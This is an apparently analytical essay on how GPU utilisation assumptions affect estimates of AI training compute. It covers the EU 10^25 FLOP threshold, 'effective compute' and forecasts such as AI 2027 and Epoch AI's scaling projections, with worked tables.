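Suppose a developer trains a dense model on 8,192 H100s for 40 days. The chips could perform 2.80 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in that time at their BF16 peak, so the run crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if utilisation is above 35.7%. Steady-state MFU is 38%, effective training time is 90% of the 40 days, and the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory. The monitoring screen shows a GPU utilisation of 95%.

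| Value used for U | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOPs) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU over all 40 days | 34.2% | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Steady-state MFU | 38.0% | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| HFU over all 40 days | 45.6% | 1.28 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| The Commission's example value | 50.0% | 1.40 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| GPU utilisation from the monitoring screen | 95.0% | 2.66 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The first row follows the Commission's method most closely, since it covers the whole period of use and leaves out recomputation. It puts the model 4% below the threshold. The steady-state figure is 11% higher, which is well within the permitted error, but it puts the model above the threshold.

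With a 30% margin, the true value could be on either side of the threshold whenever the reported value is between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵. For example, a reported value of 9.6 × 10²⁴ allows for a true value between 6.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.24 × 10²⁵. The annex does not explain what should happen in such cases.

Small changes in what the developer counts would also put this run above 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer's MFU leaves out attention, and attention would add 9% as in NVIDIA's count for Llama 3, including it raises the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵. If half of the lost time went on steps that the run later had to repeat, including those steps raises the total to 1.01 × 10²⁵.

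Training data written by other models can have the same effect. The Commission requires developers to count the forward passes used to generate such data, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, generating three trillion tokens for this run with a 100-billion-parameter model would add 6 × 10²³ FLOPs and bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues had suggested excluding this compute when the data could be reused for other models, which would keep the run below the threshold.

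A developer using the hardware method should calculate the compute for text generation separately, because generation usually has much lower utilisation than training. If chips generating text at 5% utilisation were counted at the training run's 38%, the estimate of their compute would be 7.6 times too high.

Many models are far enough from the threshold that their exact utilisation doesn't affect which side they fall on. Llama 3 405B's published GPU-hours put it above 10²⁵ FLOPs at any utilisation over about 9%. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours come to only 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs even at 100% of the BF16 peak. V3 used FP8, so this is not a strict limit, but it would have needed to average just over half the FP8 peak to cross the threshold, about three times what it achieved in pre-training.

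A default utilisation value would misclassify Beam. Assuming 40% utilisation puts its pre-training compute slightly above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, while the count from parameters and tokens is only a third of the threshold. A regulator who knew only the number of chips and the dates of the run could not tell that Beam was below the threshold. They would need the measured MFU or the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, all of which Reflection published.

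## Utilisation in forecasts of effective compute

Like the regulator in the Beam example, forecasters of AI progress can estimate how many chips a company will have more easily than how well it will use them. Two prominent forecasts use a utilisation of 40%, which is reasonable for a large dense model in a 16-bit format but too high for much of the training they cover.

### Two meanings of "effective compute"

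"Effective compute" sometimes means peak capacity multiplied by utilisation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a BF16 peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so at 40% MFU its effective capacity is 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a proposal for metering computing resources, adjusts for more factors. It gives peak rate an initial weight of 35% and also rates hardware on memory size, memory speed, network speed and energy efficiency.

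AI forecasters usually use "effective compute" to mean training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Heim and Koessler describe it as the training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the better algorithms. If a run uses 10²⁶ FLOPs, and methods from the reference year would have needed three times as many for the same result, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Epoch AI calls the amounts before and after this adjustment "physical FLOP" and "effective FLOP" in its *Direct Approach interactive model*, a tool for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive.

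Readers who confuse the two meanings may discount algorithm-adjusted compute for utilisation. This would deduct utilisation twice, because training compute already reflects it. From here on, effective compute means the algorithm-adjusted amount.

The algorithmic gain is itself uncertain because it depends on the measure of performance, the reference model and the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language network, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save proportionally more compute in larger runs, so no single multiplier fits runs of every size.

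### From installed chips to effective compute

Let N be the number of chips a company uses, s the share it gives to one training run, t the length of the run in seconds, P the peak rate per chip and U the utilisation. If A is the algorithmic gain since the reference year, then

training compute = N × s × t × P × U,

effective compute = training compute × A.

A forecast that starts from all the chips in the world needs one more factor, the company's share of them. The next table gives an example based on OpenAI. The number of chips comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which converts different chips into the equivalent number of H100s. The share, duration and utilisation are assumptions. The algorithmic gain is one year of progress at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 3 times a year (range 2 to 6).

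| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | |
| Share given to one run | 25% | 436,000 H100-equivalents |
| Duration, at the BF16 peak | 100 days | 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOPs |
| Utilisation | 40% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs of training compute |
| Algorithmic gain over the previous year | 3 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs of effective compute |

The share of a company's compute given to one run is often less certain than utilisation. In its 2024 study of how far training could scale by 2030, Epoch AI suggested that a company might put 80% of its chips into its largest run, which over six months would be 40% of a year's chip time. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so if the 9.6% still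 held, final runs would have used about 5% of the total.

The two figures measure different things, since Epoch AI was estimating what a company could do if it concentrated its resources. But they differ by a factor of eight, which is larger than the factor of 3.6 that comes from replacing a utilisation of 40% with 11%. The example in the table uses about 7% of a year's chip time, which is close to the past pattern.

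### How a faster program can count twice

Better training software can raise utilisation, and some researchers also count it as algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The list deliberately includes improvements in hardware utilisation, and some entries, such as the work by Korthikanti and colleagues on recomputation, do the same mathematics more efficiently. Barnett was studying how much compute researchers needed to develop each innovation, so his paper doesn't count any improvement twice. A forecaster who used a list like this to estimate A and also raised U would count the utilisation improvements twice.

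The methods of Korthikanti and colleagues, for example, let the same chips train a model of GPT-3's size 1.32 times as fast. A forecaster who multiplied both U and A by 1.32 would raise effective compute by a factor of 1.74.

How to avoid this depends on how researchers measured A. If they compared the model FLOPs needed to reach a given performance, A excludes gains from faster software, which belong only in U. If they compared chip-hours or dollars, A already includes any rise in utilisation, and the forecaster should keep U at its value in the reference year. A comparison in dollars also includes cheaper hardware, which the forecaster must not count again as growth in N or P.

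In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of gain using records from a competition in which programmers train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100s. With help from AI models, he estimated the number of FLOPs used in each record run. Nearly all the speed-up between 2024 and 2026 came from needing fewer FLOPs, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But the contestants started from well-optimised software, so they had little utilisation left to gain.

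Gundlach therefore also looked at an earlier period. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 XL cost an estimated $43,000–50,000 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Of the saving, Gundlach attributed a factor of about 11 to cheaper hardware and 3 to using fewer FLOPs. Using the higher 2019 estimate, this leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better utilisation and other software gains.

That remainder could easily be wrong. Gundlach warns that some inputs could be off by a factor of four, and his hardware comparison uses 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, which is its peak rate for sparse BF16 or dense FP8. If the 2024 run used BF16, the correct peak was half as high, hardware became only about 5.5 times cheaper per FLOP, and the remainder doubles to about 4.5.

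Software improvements can also leave U unchanged. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* that engineers have to keep improving their programs just to hold utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. An outsider who sees the same percentage every year would credit the whole increase in training compute to hardware. Byrnes first estimated that such optimisations had brought gains of up to 20 times, but rewrote the passage after a reader pointed out that the MFU of large runs had varied by less than a factor of two in six years. Large software gains are compatible with a stable MFU, because without the new software MFU would probably have fallen.

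Mixture-of-experts models pose a different accounting problem because they raise A and lower U together. In the earlier example, such a model needed a fifth of the FLOPs but ran at half the MFU, so it cut chip-hours by a factor of 2.5. A forecaster who counted the fivefold algorithmic gain but kept the dense model's utilisation would overestimate the saving by a factor of two.

### What forecasters assume

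*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, is the best-known recent example. Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027. The leading company's share of that stock would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, so its compute would grow by a factor of about 3.4. Dean assumes 40% MFU in the chart of this trend but uses different values elsewhere in the forecast.

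| Source | What the figure covers | Utilisation | Peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | Largest possible run by 2030 | 40% | FP8 |
| Dean | Growth in the leading company's compute | 40% | 16-bit |
| Dean | The company's whole compute budget | 30% | 16-bit |
| Dean | Pre-training | 35% | 16-bit |
| Dean | Post-training | 20% | 16-bit |
| Denain and Wu | Pre-training of released models | 15–35% | BF16, or FP8 for one model |
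| Denain and Wu | Reinforcement learning | 5–20% | BF16, or FP8 for one model |

Dean's projected training runs imply utilisation below 40%. Agent-1, a fictional model in the scenario, trains from July 2025 to February 2026. The company has 9% of the world's 18 million H100-equivalents and uses 40% of its compute for training, equivalent to 648,000 H100s. At a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s each, these could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOPs over eight months. Dean projects 4 × 10²⁷, or 29% of that. The same calculation gives 20–33% for the other four runs, although Dean's rounding makes each figure approximate.

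Epoch AI's 40% is a much stronger assumption than Dean's, because it applies to the FP8 peak. At that rate an H100 performs 800 TFLOP/s, twice what Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B and slightly more than the best BF16 matrix multiplication measured on the chip. FP8 makes such a rate physically possible, but DeepSeek-V3, which trained largely in FP8 on chips with the same peak, averaged about 17% of that peak by the rule of six. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a dense model might achieve a higher utilisation.

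In its full model, Epoch AI drew utilisation, along with the other inputs, from a probability distribution. It also correlated some inputs so that, for example, longer training runs tended to go with slower improvement in chips. None of these correlations involved utilisation, although an appendix acknowledges that utilisation gets worse with scale. The simulations could therefore combine very large runs with high utilisation more often than they should.

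Denain and Wu's lower range dates from March 2026, but they chose it for past training runs on H800 GPUs, so it is not a general revision of the 40% assumption.

### How much an error matters

A forecaster can convert an error in utilisation into time. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, lowering the assumed utilisation from U₀ to U₁ delays the date at which a run reaches any given size by

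ln(U₀ / U₁) ÷ ln(g) years.

The next table applies this to three growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, with a range of 3.7 to 4.6, so the 4.5 in the first column is near the top of that range. The middle column uses Dean's rate for the leading company, and the last shows much slower future growth.

| Change in assumed utilisation | Change in compute | 4.5 times a year | 3.4 times a year | 2 times a year |
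|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 30% | Divided by 1.3 | 2 months later | 3 months later | 5 months later |
| 40% to 20% | Halved | 6 months later | 7 months later | 12 months later |
| 40% to 11% | Divided by 3.6 | 10 months later | 13 months later | 22 months later |
| 40% to 80% | Doubled | 6 months earlier | 7 months earlier | 12 months earlier |

The delays are shorter for effective compute because algorithms improve at the same time. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5 a year, and replacing a utilisation of 40% with 11% delays the forecast by six months.

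The same error shifts a forecast by more time when growth is slower, and growth may be about to slow. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, power would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. If chips also kept improving at the recent rate, computing power would grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year, close to the rate in the middle column.

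A forecaster should be careful about using the table's 11% figure, reported for xAI, as U. If it is an average across a fleet that includes idle chips and experiments, it already accounts for part of s, the share of chips given to the run. Multiplying it by s would then deduct the idle chips twice.

### Wrong levels and wrong trends

A constant proportional error in assumed utilisation does not affect the estimated growth rate of training compute. If every run since 2018 had an MFU of 20% and a forecaster assumed 40%, every estimate of training compute would be twice too high, but the estimated annual growth rate would still be correct.

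Some forecasts depend only on that growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, in terms of the time a person needs, that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. In their model, this length depends on effective compute, and research spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. They derive a simple rule:

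future growth of task length = past growth of task length × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth),

with each growth rate measured on a logarithmic scale. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they forecast that agents will be able to complete month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continued.

Whitfill and colleagues had to convert OpenAI's spending into FLOPs, which they say involved "guesswork" about chips, prices and utilisation. Their dates would not change if they assumed a wrong but constant utilisation, but they would change if the assumed trend were wrong. If utilisation halved between 2018 and 2025 while the conversion held it constant, estimated compute would have grown about 10% too fast each year, and the model would underestimate the progress from each unit of compute growth.

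The level matters when a forecast compares the supply of chips or electricity with a fixed requirement. Epoch AI's 2024 study does this. Its projection of a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030 comes from extending the trend in training compute from Llama 3 405B, without any assumption about utilisation. But the number of chips needed for such a run depends directly on utilisation:

| Utilisation, as a share of the FP8 peak | H100-equivalents needed for six months |
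|---|---|
| 40% | 16 million |
| 20% | 32 million |
| 11% | 58 million |

Epoch AI estimated that 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents could be available for the run, with a median of 100 million. The median supply is enough in every row, so the conclusion about chips does not depend much on the 40% utilisation figure. A supply of 20 million is enough only at 40%.

The margin for error is smaller for electricity. Epoch AI calculated that the run would need about 6 gigawatts, partly by assuming that FP8 would double the work done per watt. Without any gain from FP8, the run would need about 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied company could probably assemble 8 gigawatts across several sites, with a range of 2 to 45. Power was already the tightest constraint in the study, so the feasibility of such a run could depend on whether the assumption about FP8 holds.

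Utilisation has contributed little to past growth in training compute. When Epoch AI split that growth into its causes, it had utilisation figures for only 22 models. Among these, utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 a year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left utilisation out of its main analysis because the sample and the effect were both small. The interval includes no change, which would fit the flat utilisation of dense models since 2022.

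Even a real upward trend in utilisation could not last. At 1.1 times a year, utilisation would rise from 40% to 80% in about seven years, and 80% is roughly the highest measured for a single large BF16 matrix multiplication on an H100. That rise would double training compute once. If it took four years instead, it would multiply annual growth in training compute by 1.19, but only for those four years.

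Training time also has a limit, which matters more than the limit on utilisation. Epoch AI found that frontier runs had become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. The trend would reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, compute growth would fall from 4.2 times a year to about 3 times. Losing the factor of 1.1 from utilisation instead would reduce it from 4.2 to 3.8 times.

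### Whether utilisation will fall or rise

Reinforcement learning is the strongest reason to expect each chip to deliver less training compute. Dean expects post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, to grow from 40% of the compute used for training in 2024 to 95% in late 2027. At his utilisation values of 35% for pre-training and 20% for post-training, the average would fall from 29% to 21%. If post-training utilisation were 10%, which is within Denain and Wu's range for reinforcement learning, the average would fall from 25% to 11%. Dean keeps utilisation at 30% for the company's whole budget throughout the period.

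Better scheduling, like that of Kang and colleagues, could prevent some of this fall, but generating text would still use little of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

A continued shift to mixture-of-experts models would also lower utilisation. This should lower forecasts of training compute but not necessarily of effective compute, since these models need fewer FLOPs to reach the same quality.

Smaller number formats can lower utilisation without reducing the work a chip does. Hu's FP4 run reached 21.9% of the FP4 peak, so a forecaster who assumed 40% would overestimate the chip's speed by a factor of 1.8. Forecasting the achieved FLOP/s per chip avoids this problem.

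The evidence for a rise is weaker. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks should reduce the time spent waiting for data, but the first results show no clear gain. Hu's dense model had about the same utilisation on GB200s as good runs on H100s, and Beam reached only 21% on B300s.

AI-written software could help more, because it makes it easier to tune programs for each new chip and model. The higher MFU that He and colleagues reported for their AI-written program is only weak evidence, because it is unclear how the rival program counted FLOPs. But Huawei's work on Pangu Ultra MoE suggests that better software could help poorly tuned runs a lot. AI agents could also tune the many small experiments that engineers don't tune now.

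Utilisation of 40% remains a sensible assumption for a large dense model in BF16, but 20–30% of the BF16 peak fits the evidence better for a company's training as a whole. The lower end of that range is more likely if reinforcement learning grows as Dean expects.
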